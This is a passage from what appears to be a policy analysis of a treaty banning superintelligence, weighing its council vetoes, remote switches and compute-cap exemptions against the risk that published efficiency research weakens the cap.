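The treaty does best at preserving the means of resistance. It bars everyone from building superintelligence, so neither government gets the exclusive capabilities that Davidson and colleagues fear. Each can block the other on the council, and every country keeps its own army and courts. The treaty's main weaknesses are the remote switches and the exemptions from the cap. It could require several governments to approve each use of a switch, and it could deny exemptions to its own staff.

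The drawback of these changes is that scientists could again publish ways to train powerful models with less computation if the legislatures let the research limits lapse. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, two years of open research would let a developer do with 10²⁴ operations what takes nine times as many today. Legislators could lower the cap to compensate, but the new limit would affect more people, and nobody could take back the published methods.
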